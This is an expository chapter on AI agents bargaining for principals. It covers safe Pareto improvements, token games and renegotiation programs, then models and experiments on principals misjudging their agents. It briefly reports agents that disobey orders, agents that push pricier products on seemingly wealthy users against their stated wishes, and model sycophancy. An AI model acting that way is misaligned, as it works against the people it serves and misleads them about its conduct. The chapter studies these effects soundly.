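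In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) define a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the agents' instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as she would have been without it. The principals can accept such a change without predicting what the agents will do. They only need some assumptions about how the agents' behaviour in one game relates to their behaviour in another.

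### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to judge the situation better than it could. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can do either with or without an army. The payoffs to the countries, with Aliceland's first, are:

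| | B demands, army | B refrains, army | B demands, no army | B refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A refrains, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A demands, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **A refrains, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army than without one, whatever the other does. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left corner, where the danger is that both countries demand the desert and go to war. This smaller game has two equilibria in which one country demands the desert and the other refrains. In a third, each demands it with probability 1/4, so war breaks out one time in sixteen.

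If the parliaments agreed on the likely result, they could replace the dispute with a lottery that was better for both. But if each parliament expects its own commission to win the desert, each expects a payoff of 2. No lottery can satisfy both, because the two payoffs never add up to more than 2. A parliament may also claim to be this confident when it isn't. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give such posturing as one reason why principals may be unable to learn each other's true expectations.

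Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different agreement. Both parliaments tell their commissions not to raise an army, and to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were a war:

| What the commissions do, without armies | Payoffs they act on | Payoffs the countries get |
|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
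| **Both refrain** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The false payoffs in the first row are essential. If the commissions acted on the real payoffs, each would do better by demanding, whatever the other did, and both countries would always get 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert would then be worse off.

Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on the other's, because if Bobbesia disarmed unconditionally, Aliceland could keep its army and get 5. Each parliament therefore tells its commission to play the substitute game if the other commission has a matching instruction, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. A country that gives any other instruction then gets at most 0, and it would get at least 0 in the substitute game, so the two instructions are a program equilibrium.

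### Why no outcome gets worse

The argument compares what the commissions would have done with what they will do now:

1. The commissions never choose a strictly dominated move, meaning one that is worse than some other move whatever the opponent does. Removing such moves also doesn't change how they play. They would therefore play the original game just as they would play a game with only the two armed moves.
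2. The game with two armed moves has the same structure as the substitute game. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if we can pair up their moves so that each player's payoffs in one game equal a positive multiple of their payoffs in the other, plus a constant. Here the payoffs are identical.
3. The commissions play isomorphic games in corresponding ways. A commission that would have demanded the desert with an army now demands it without one, and a commission that would have refrained still refrains.
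4. Each original outcome therefore leads to one particular new outcome. War, which costs each country 3, becomes an unarmed clash worth 1 to each. The other three outcomes keep their payoffs.

Nobody had to work out which outcome the commissions would have reached. Each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1 if the commissions would have played the third equilibrium, and nothing changes if they would never have gone to war.

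To show that the assumptions in steps 1 and 3 are compatible, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine agents who each own a book of advice with one page for every possible game structure. An agent removes the dominated moves from its game, finds the page with the matching structure, regardless of what the moves are called, and follows the advice there.

Sometimes only one principal has to change her instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource, and each chooses which of two projects to work on. By default, the first robot steals as much of the resource as it can, so the second restricts access, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can commit it not to steal, and give it false payoffs that preserve the original structure of the choice between projects. The second robot then has no reason to restrict access. Both owners' payoffs rise by at least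 1 in each of the four possible outcomes, although nobody knows which projects the robots will choose.

### Would a language model play both games alike?

A language model's choice in a game may depend on how the game is described to it. Schelling made a similar point about people, who often coordinate on whichever option stands out because of its name or setting. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if the context matters, it should count as part of the game. Their assumption would then apply only if the principals could carry the context over to the substitute game.

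That may be difficult. Researchers have found that models' strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma change with the language of the prompt (see the earlier chapter). A model might also demand the desert more readily when it doesn't have to send an army. Suppose Aliceland would have won the original dispute, but both commissions demand the desert in the substitute game because doing so sounds more peaceful there. Aliceland then gets 1 instead of 2, so the change wasn't safe for it.

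The assumption about dominated moves can fail too. Cooperation is strictly dominated in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, yet a model trained to be considerate may cooperate anyway. Suppose two such models would have refrained without armies in the Demand Game, giving each country 1. In the substitute game, one of them might demand the desert and leave the other country with 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that the assumption also becomes implausible if the agents can make further commitments or meet repeatedly, as many AI agents will. In the journal version, they add the assumption that the agents have no conflicting incentives of their own.

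Principals could run their models on both descriptions many times and compare the results. Similar outcome frequencies would be encouraging, but they wouldn't prove that a particular pair of agents would have reached the corresponding outcome in a particular dispute. Alternatively, the principals could keep the original wording, tell their agents to choose between the armed moves as usual, and then carry out something less harmful if both choose to demand. This avoids the problem of different names, though a model may still act differently if it has information that no war will follow.

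### Promises that others can check

Bobbesia also has to trust that Aliceland's commission treats a harmless clash as a war. Bobbesia can't verify this by watching the commission, which might demand the desert under either set of payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that checking an agent's goals requires a detailed view of how it makes decisions. They study promises that others can check afterwards by observing what everybody did, so a court or fear of a bad reputation could enforce them.

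One method is a token game, in which the players or their agents choose moves that have no effect in themselves, such as words written on paper. They commit beforehand to carry out a particular plan for each combination of moves.

In the paper's example, two countries dispute a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the whole passage or only the disputed part, and can back its claim with a navy or just an announcement. Claiming the whole passage is strictly dominated, so by default both claim the disputed part. The token game changes the payoffs as follows:

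| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **Only one sends its navy** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Both send navies** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the structure is the same. (The paper prints −5.5 in the last row, but its formula gives −4.) The countries reach these averages with public lotteries. For example, if only one country writes "navy", they draw between two outcomes of the original game. The country that wrote it gets 8 with probability two thirds and −1 otherwise, so it averages 5.

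No agent needs false goals here, and the countries can play the token game themselves. However, the commitment is strange when both write "navy", because to average −4 they have to toss a coin between sharing the passage, worth 2 each, and fighting a war, worth −10 each. If the coin lands on war, both would rather abandon the agreement. If they expect this, they have less reason to avoid writing "navy", and the token game no longer has the structure it was designed to preserve. The same renegotiation problem can undo a manager's contract.

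In the Demand Game, the threat of a costly clash came from false payoffs, which are hard to verify, and in the sea passage it comes from a real risk of war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's later paper offers a way to keep a real threat without wasting anything, at least if the principals can make up for a loss with money.

Suppose two agents can each dare or swerve. If both dare, each principal loses 9, and in every other case their payoffs add up to 6. The principals commit that if both agents dare in a token game, the principals will carry out one of the other outcomes and pay 24 to whoever holds a ticket. They divide the cost so that each still ends up with −9. They sell the ticket in advance and split the proceeds.

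A buyer who thinks each agent will dare with probability 1/6 values the ticket at 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67. At that price, each principal gains about 0.33 whatever happens. The agents still have the same reason to avoid a clash, but the loss from it now goes to the ticket holder, who has no reason to let the principals cancel the payment.

This works in almost every game where the total payoff isn't fixed. The buyer must have no influence over the agents, and the principals must make no other commitments before the sale, since such commitments could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The principals also shouldn't learn the price until the game is over, because the price would reveal how likely the buyer thinks a clash is.

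### Does a gentler conflict invite tougher demands?

In the substitute Demand Game, the commissions still act as if a clash were terrible, but the parliaments know that it isn't. If Bobbesia's commission demands the desert, Aliceland actually gets 1 from a clash and 0 from refraining, so its parliament would like to replace its commission with one that always makes demands. If Bobbesia's parliament does the same, both countries get 1, and whichever would otherwise have won the desert is worse off. The improvement is safe only if each side uses the agent it would have used anyway, and the other side can't easily check this.

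For this reason, a principal might refuse to soften a conflict. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask when self-interested principals would agree to soften one. Their principals do have beliefs, possibly wrong, about each other's programs, and each submits the program that maximises her expected payoff given those beliefs.

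For example, two AI assistants might have to schedule a meeting for Ana and Ben. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben, slot 2 is worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Ben, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting, and Ana and Ben both get 0. Each principal may tell their assistant to insist on their favourite slot because they think the other assistant will probably give way.

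To limit the damage, Ana and Ben can submit renegotiation programs. Each contains a default program, which might accept only slot 1. When two renegotiation programs are paired, each works out what outcome the two defaults would produce. If both propose the same improvement on that outcome, such as slot 3 instead of no meeting, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each principal will add some form of renegotiation to her default program if two conditions hold. She must prefer having the option to renegotiate when it makes no difference to her expected payoff, and she must be certain that a program that doesn't end up renegotiating with hers will treat it just as it would have treated her default. Ana fears that Ben's program will stop giving way once it detects that she is willing to compromise, and the second condition largely rules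 this out by assumption.

Their other main result addresses this fear more directly. Under similar assumptions, each principal is willing to renegotiate at least as far as her lowest payoff across all Pareto-optimal outcomes. Only slots 1 and 2 are Pareto-optimal here, so this payoff is 1 for both Ana and Ben, the same as they get in slot 3.

Suppose Ana's program insists on slot 1 but will settle for slot 3 if Ben's program holds out. Ben gets 1 whether his program gives way or holds out, so Ana's willingness to settle gives his program no positive reason to hold out. If slot 3 were worth 1.5 to each of them, Ben would gain from his program holding out. The substitute Demand Game has this incentive problem, because a country gets 1 by holding out against a demand and 0 by giving way.

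Ana and Ben can get this guarantee without agreeing on one particular improvement, but the guarantee can be modest. If the two armed moves were the whole Demand Game, each country would be guaranteed only 0 instead of −3, while the substitute game gives both 1 after a clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their assumptions can't guarantee more in general, even if the programs renegotiate repeatedly.

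In the model, each program can read the other exactly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that this transparency might also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

### Choosing a game for other people

The same reasoning can help someone who sets the rules for others. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider someone who chooses which of several games a group will play. Suppose a new version of a game doubles every payoff and then adds 4. If no original payoff was below −4, the new version is at least as good for everyone, whichever equilibrium the players choose.

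The regulator in the chapter on choosing models had to average over equilibria to compare sets of rules. A regulator who made only safe improvements wouldn't need to, but she would often find that neither of two sets of rules was a safe improvement on the other. She could also judge outcomes by some standard other than the players' payoffs. For example, an online marketplace might look for rules certain to raise its own revenue, and those rules could leave its customers worse off.

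Checking whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete when the assumptions about how outcomes in different games correspond can be arbitrary, so no known method is fast in every case. But under assumptions like the two used for the Demand Game, an efficient algorithm can find every safe improvement for any finite list of games by repeatedly combining pairs of correspondences, as in the proof above.

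### How often an improvement exists

The Demand Game has a safe improvement because an unarmed dispute happens to have the same structure as an armed one. To find out how common such opportunities are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's later paper tested 350,000 random games between two players. Each player had from three to nine moves, and every payoff was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The table shows the percentage of games in which each method could produce a safe improvement:

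| Method | Any improvement | Only one player can gain | Both can gain, same favourite | Both can gain, different favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agree on a single outcome** | 7.5% | 0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| **Change the agents' goals** | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| **Change goals, with payments** | 12.1% | 0% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| **Token game** | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| **Token game, with payments** | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

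Changing the agents' goals, as in the Demand Game, worked in only 6.4% of the games, less often than agreeing on one outcome that is better than everything the players might otherwise reach. Token games worked slightly more often, and adding payments between the players raised their success rate to 46.3%.

In most of those cases, however, only one player could gain. In one of the paper's examples, the players again dare or swerve, but the first player's best outcome gives her 6 and the other player 1. The token game reduces her loss in a clash from 9 to 6 and leaves the second player's payoffs unchanged. She can't safely share this gain by paying him a fixed fee, because if the agents reach her best outcome, she gains nothing and the fee leaves her worse off. He has no reason to refuse the change or to put any effort into it. Both players could gain in about 13% of games.

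When several improvements exist, the players also have to choose one, which can restart the argument they were trying to avoid. Changing the agents' goals causes the least disagreement. In 97% of the games where it worked, both players preferred the same improvement. Payments make disagreement more common, because the players can divide the gains in many ways.

These percentages depend on how the researchers generated the games. Ties between payoffs almost never occur when payoffs are random. The Demand Game's improvement relies on ties, since three of its four outcomes keep exactly the same payoffs. Ties may be more common in real disputes. If two companies' agents are deciding who gets a contract, for example, the contract may be worth the same whether the agents threaten each other with lawsuits or with a coin toss.

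## Does the analysis hold when principals misjudge their own agents?

Principals don't have to predict what their agents will do if they can use a safe Pareto improvement, but many games don't have one. In those games, a principal has to predict what her instructions will lead to.

An equilibrium among principals depends on these forecasts being correct. If Ana's forecast is wrong, she may have no reason to choose the instruction the theory predicts. Hadfield and Koh add that small differences between AI agents and people can grow once the agents respond to each other, and that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

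How well the analysis holds up depends on what the principal doesn't know about her agent. The agent may act at random with odds she knows (chance), she may not know the odds but have sound beliefs about them (uncertainty), or her beliefs may be wrong (error). Ordinary game theory can handle chance and uncertainty, but error needs different tools.

### Agents that sometimes disobey

Take an invented example in which Ana's and Ben's agents bargain, and each agent can be soft or hard. Game theorists call a game with these payoffs Chicken (Ana's payoff comes first):

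| | Ben's agent is soft | Ben's agent is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent is soft** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana's agent is hard** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each principal orders their agent to be soft or hard. If the agents obey, Ana's best order is the opposite of Ben's. She gains 1 by ordering "hard" when he orders "soft", and loses 1 by ordering "hard" when he does too.

Now suppose each agent disobeys either order with probability *e*, and both principals know this. The gain and the loss both shrink from 1 to (1 − 2*e*)², with one factor of 1 − 2*e* because Ana's order has less influence on her agent and the other because Ben's has less influence on his. If *e* is 0.1, the gain and the loss are each 0.64. As long as *e* is below one half, the best orders stay the same, but a principal loses less by choosing the wrong one.

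Disobedience can also change the game. Suppose the agents always obey "soft", but an agent told to be hard obeys only 40% of the time and is otherwise soft. The principals' average payoffs are then:

| | Ben orders "soft" | Ben orders "hard" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana orders "soft"** | 3, 3 | 2.2, 3.4 |
| **Ana orders "hard"** | 3.4, 2.2 | 2.28, 2.28 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which ordering "hard" means defecting. If the principals know about the 40%, the usual analysis still works, but they must apply it to this table instead of the first one.

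*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Quanyan Zhu, 2025) gives a general definition of equilibrium for such cases. Each player chooses a prompt, and a language model turns the prompt into probabilities of different actions. Two prompts are in equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other. If each player has a finite list of prompts and can choose among them at random, at least one equilibrium exists.

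Zhu also proves that a player who can act only through prompts never does better against a fixed opponent than one who can choose any behaviour. In the example, Ana gets at most 3.4 against a soft agent, because no order makes her own agent reliably hard. But when both players are choosing, more control may not help. With fully obedient agents, Chicken has an equilibrium in which each principal picks an order by tossing a coin and averages only 2.

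Zhu illustrates the definition with rock-paper-scissors. One player has seen the opponent choose scissors half of the time, and can tell the model to exploit this. The model in the example responds by playing paper 60% of the time, although paper loses to scissors. An equilibrium over prompts can accommodate even an agent like this, provided that its principal knows how it responds. (The example can't show much else. Zhu reports small positive payoffs for this player, but the stated probabilities give an average of zero for every pair of prompts, so every pair is an equilibrium.)

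The definition doesn't address the objection about prediction, because it takes the model's response to each prompt as fixed and evaluates the prompts by their true results, which the principals may not know.

### When the odds are unknown

A principal with sound beliefs can average over the possibilities. Suppose Ana thinks agents obey "hard" either 10% or 70% of the time, and that the two rates are equally likely. The average is still 40%. If Ben's agent runs on a different model, and its rate has the same odds but is independent of the rate for Ana's agent, all the average payoffs stay as they were in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

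If both agents run on the same model, they are either both obedient or both disobedient. Two agents told to be hard will then clash 25% of the time instead of 16%, and their principals will average only 2.10. Ana would get 2.2 by ordering "soft" instead, so the principals are back in a game of Chicken. She can work this out only if she knows which model Ben is using.

Shared models cause a similar problem for whole markets. Hadfield and Koh note that mistakes by AI shoppers won't distort prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But when millions of shoppers rely on the same model, their mistakes may not be independent.

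A principal may also look for an instruction that works reasonably well however the agent responds. *Economics of Prompting AI* (2026) studies a principal who tells a language model how important each task is, without knowing exactly how the language model turns this into effort. The best rule in the paper's model is to exaggerate the importance of every task by the same factor. In an experiment with 324 maths problems and GPT-4o-mini, this rule produced more correct answers than the other strategies tested.

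That principal has no opponent, but in bargaining an opponent can exploit a safe rule. If Ana knows nothing about Ben's order or how well agents obey "hard", she can guarantee herself a payoff of at least 1 by ordering "soft", whereas "hard" might get her 0. But if Ben knows she reasons this way, he can order "hard" and leave her with as little as 1.

Ana doesn't always need precise knowledge, though. If she expects Ben to order "hard", her best order depends only on whether his agent will actually be hard more than half the time. How often her own agent obeys affects how much she gains or loses, but not which order is better, as long as it sometimes obeys. If she and Ben use the same model, any mistake she makes about the model also applies to his agent.

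### When beliefs are wrong

Suppose agents obey "hard" 40% of the time, but Ana assumes they always obey, so she still thinks she is playing Chicken. If she correctly expects Ben to order "hard", she orders "soft" and expects to get 1. She averages 2.2, but would have averaged 2.28 by ordering "hard". Because her result is better than she expected, she may not suspect a mistake.

Her error lowers her payoff by only 0.08 but raises Ben's from 2.28 to 3.4. An analyst who knew the true payoffs but not Ana's beliefs would wrongly predict that both principals order "hard".

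In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) analyse errors that last. Each player's strategy must still be a best reply to their beliefs, but those beliefs need to be correct only about what happens in equilibrium. They can be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes.

Fudenberg and Levine's definition concerns beliefs about opponents, but we can apply the same idea to instructions that a principal never gives. Suppose Ana and Ben both believe that an agent told to be hard will usually insult the other side and end the talks. They both order "soft", each get 3 every time, and never see evidence against their belief. If they learned the truth, both would order "hard" and each get 2.28, so the shared error benefits both of them. If only Ana has this belief, Ben orders "hard", and she keeps getting 2.2 without finding out that ordering "hard" would get her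 2.28.

Ana also mistakenly believes that agents always obey "hard". She couldn't hold this belief in a self-confirming equilibrium in which she gives that order, because she would see her agent disobey 60% of the time.

Fudenberg and Levine (2008) point out that players may never leave a bad self-confirming equilibrium unless they experiment enough with other moves. Hadfield and Koh describe a similar trap for trading algorithms. Random losses can lead an algorithm to estimate that aggressive trading is unprofitable. It then stops trading aggressively, so it never gets the data that would correct the error.

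Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine rule out some false beliefs by assuming that players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to predict how those opponents would respond to a new move. This assumption is less helpful for predicting a language model, because its payoffs, if it has any, are unclear.

People can also be wrong about things they see all the time. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) allows for this by giving each player a limited set of explanations, which may all be false. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player believes the explanation in their set that best fits the data the players' own choices produce, and chooses the best strategy given that belief. The measure of fit, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is smaller the closer an explanation's probabilities are to the true ones. Nash equilibrium and self-confirming equilibrium are special cases in which the players'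 sets of explanations include the truth.

In the Chicken example, suppose Ana takes it for granted that her agent disobeys all orders equally often. The rate that best fits her data is then the share of all her orders that the agent has disobeyed, which depends on the orders she gives:

- If she usually orders "soft", the agent seems obedient. She can see that Ben's agent is hard less than half of the time, so she concludes that she should order "hard" more often.
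- If she always orders "hard", the agent disobeys 60% of the time. She concludes that it tends to do the opposite of what she says, so she should order "soft".
- If she orders "hard" five times out of six, the agent disobeys exactly half of her orders. She concludes that her orders make no difference, so she has no reason to change.

Only the last case is an equilibrium. Ana would do better by always ordering "hard". She could discover this by counting disobedience separately for each order, but her assumption gives her no reason to do so. Berk-Nash equilibrium is therefore useful for modeling principals who keep false beliefs about how their agents work, and experiments can test whether real people do this.

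### How well people predict AI models

*Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people expect questions that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. ChatGPT answered 82% of 414 school maths questions correctly, and its success on a question was unrelated to how hard people found it. Participants then predicted its answers. Their average prediction was close, at 80%, but they wrongly expected it to do better on questions that were easy for people. Their predictions explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's performance, while other participants' predictions of how people would do explained 39% of the variation in human performance.

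A principal could therefore judge her agent's average ability accurately and still give it the wrong jobs. Dreyfuss and Raux use Berk-Nash equilibrium to study a firm that makes this mistake. The firm decides whether to use AI for easy tasks, hard tasks, both or neither. Using it for only one kind of task is never an equilibrium, even when that would be the most profitable choice. If the AI seems much better than a worker at one kind of task, the firm concludes that it is better at the other kind too. Firms like this adopt AI too late and then use it too widely.

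*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covers a wider range of questions, drawn from 79 sets of test problems. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, trained a program to imitate them, and used it to estimate how well people's confidence in eight real models would match the models' performance.

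GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest when simulated users relied on a model whenever they thought it was more likely right than wrong. It scored lowest when mistakes were costly and users relied on a model only if they were at least 99% confident it was right, because its good answers had made them too confident about questions it would get wrong. Scores in this high-stakes case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, however, on a scale from 0 to 1. All these models are now out of date, so the results are more informative about how people reason than about current AI.

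Both experiments tested people's predictions of whether a model would be right, but a principal in a negotiation needs to know how her agent will behave. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) comes closer to testing whether people can predict that. In the study, 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support and predicted how strongly it would show various traits. The study compared their predictions with scores calculated from the model's internal activity after it had read the instructions.

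Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. But for all 15 traits, participants who predicted more of a trait tended to get higher scores for it. The predictions were therefore more accurate about which prompts would produce more of a trait than about how strong the trait would be. In the Chicken example, Ana would know that "hard" made her agent tougher than "soft", but not whether the agent would be hard 40% or 60% of the time.

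The scores are an imperfect standard because they measure activity inside a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, rather than what the chatbot said. The researchers also had to convert participants' ratings to the same scale as the scores, which could account for part of the gap. Participants who saw their chatbot's scores before talking to it trusted it more than the others did, but Karny and colleagues found no evidence that they were better at anticipating unintended behaviour.

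None of these experiments involved an opponent. A bargaining experiment could borrow its design from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), in which participants guess a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, with and without seeing its explanation. They have to predict the model's answer, even if they think that answer is wrong. Principals could guess whether their own agent would accept a particular offer, and then whether the other side's agent would.

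### Whether experience corrects the mistakes

A defender of the usual analysis can reply that principals will learn how their agents behave. An advertiser whose program bids in thousands of auctions can see what each setting earns, and a company can test its agent against many others before using it. A principal may also need to know very little. In the Chicken example, Ana only has to find out whether agents told to be hard obey more than half the time.

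Even that would take about 200 test negotiations, if the true rate is 40% and she wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50% at the usual significance level. Software could easily run these tests, but someone selling one car probably wouldn't bother, especially since she might gain little from the answer. The tests would also need a realistic stand-in for Ben's agent.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) argues that misjudgments of AI will persist. People use the same model for very different tasks, so its success at one is weak evidence of how it will do at another, and developers often release new models within months. If a new model replaced the old one halfway through Ana's tests, she would have to start again. People also tend to find out whether an AI was right only when they follow its advice. Someone who overrules it doesn't see what would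 have happened if she had followed it, much as a principal in a self-confirming equilibrium doesn't see the results of orders she never gives.

Experience doesn't always help people judge a tool, even one they use every day. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but the developers believed afterwards that they had saved time. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but the developers' failure to notice it is more relevant here.

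Overestimating an AI agent can leave a principal worse off than having no agent, even when the agent would help if she judged it correctly. In Qi and Wang's model, a worker spends time setting up each project, lets the AI attempt it, and then decides how long to spend checking the result. Suppose setup takes one unit of time. Without AI, the worker does best to spend about 1.15 more units on each project, and 68% of projects succeed. With an AI that she believes succeeds half of the time, she does best not to check at all. If it actually succeeds only 29% of the time, she finishes more projects per unit of time than she did without AI, but about 8% fewer successful ones.

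Some losses are also invisible to any one principal. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes personal AI agents that recommend more expensive products to users who seem wealthy. The effect is strongest when the user asks them not to do this. A user who sees only her own recommendations can't tell that a poorer user would have got cheaper ones. Many participants in Anthropic's marketplaces seemed not to notice that a weaker agent had got them worse deals.

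Someone who can see many users' results could detect such losses. A provider could compare recommendations for users who differ only in wealth, or publish how often its model follows an order to bargain hard. But better information won't always benefit the principals. In the Chicken example, correcting the shared belief that hard agents ruin talks would lower both payoffs from 3 to 2.28. Qi and Wang also find that a firm doesn't always gain by correcting workers who underrate its AI, because the extra care these workers take can benefit the firm.

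Principals are therefore most likely to learn from experience if they repeat the same narrow task many times with an unchanged agent. In occasional negotiations, each deal is different and the model may be new, so an analyst should draw up two payoff tables, one based on how the agents actually behave and one based on how the principals think the agents behave. The analyst can then use the principals' table to predict which instructions they will give, and the actual payoffs to work out what those instructions will get them.
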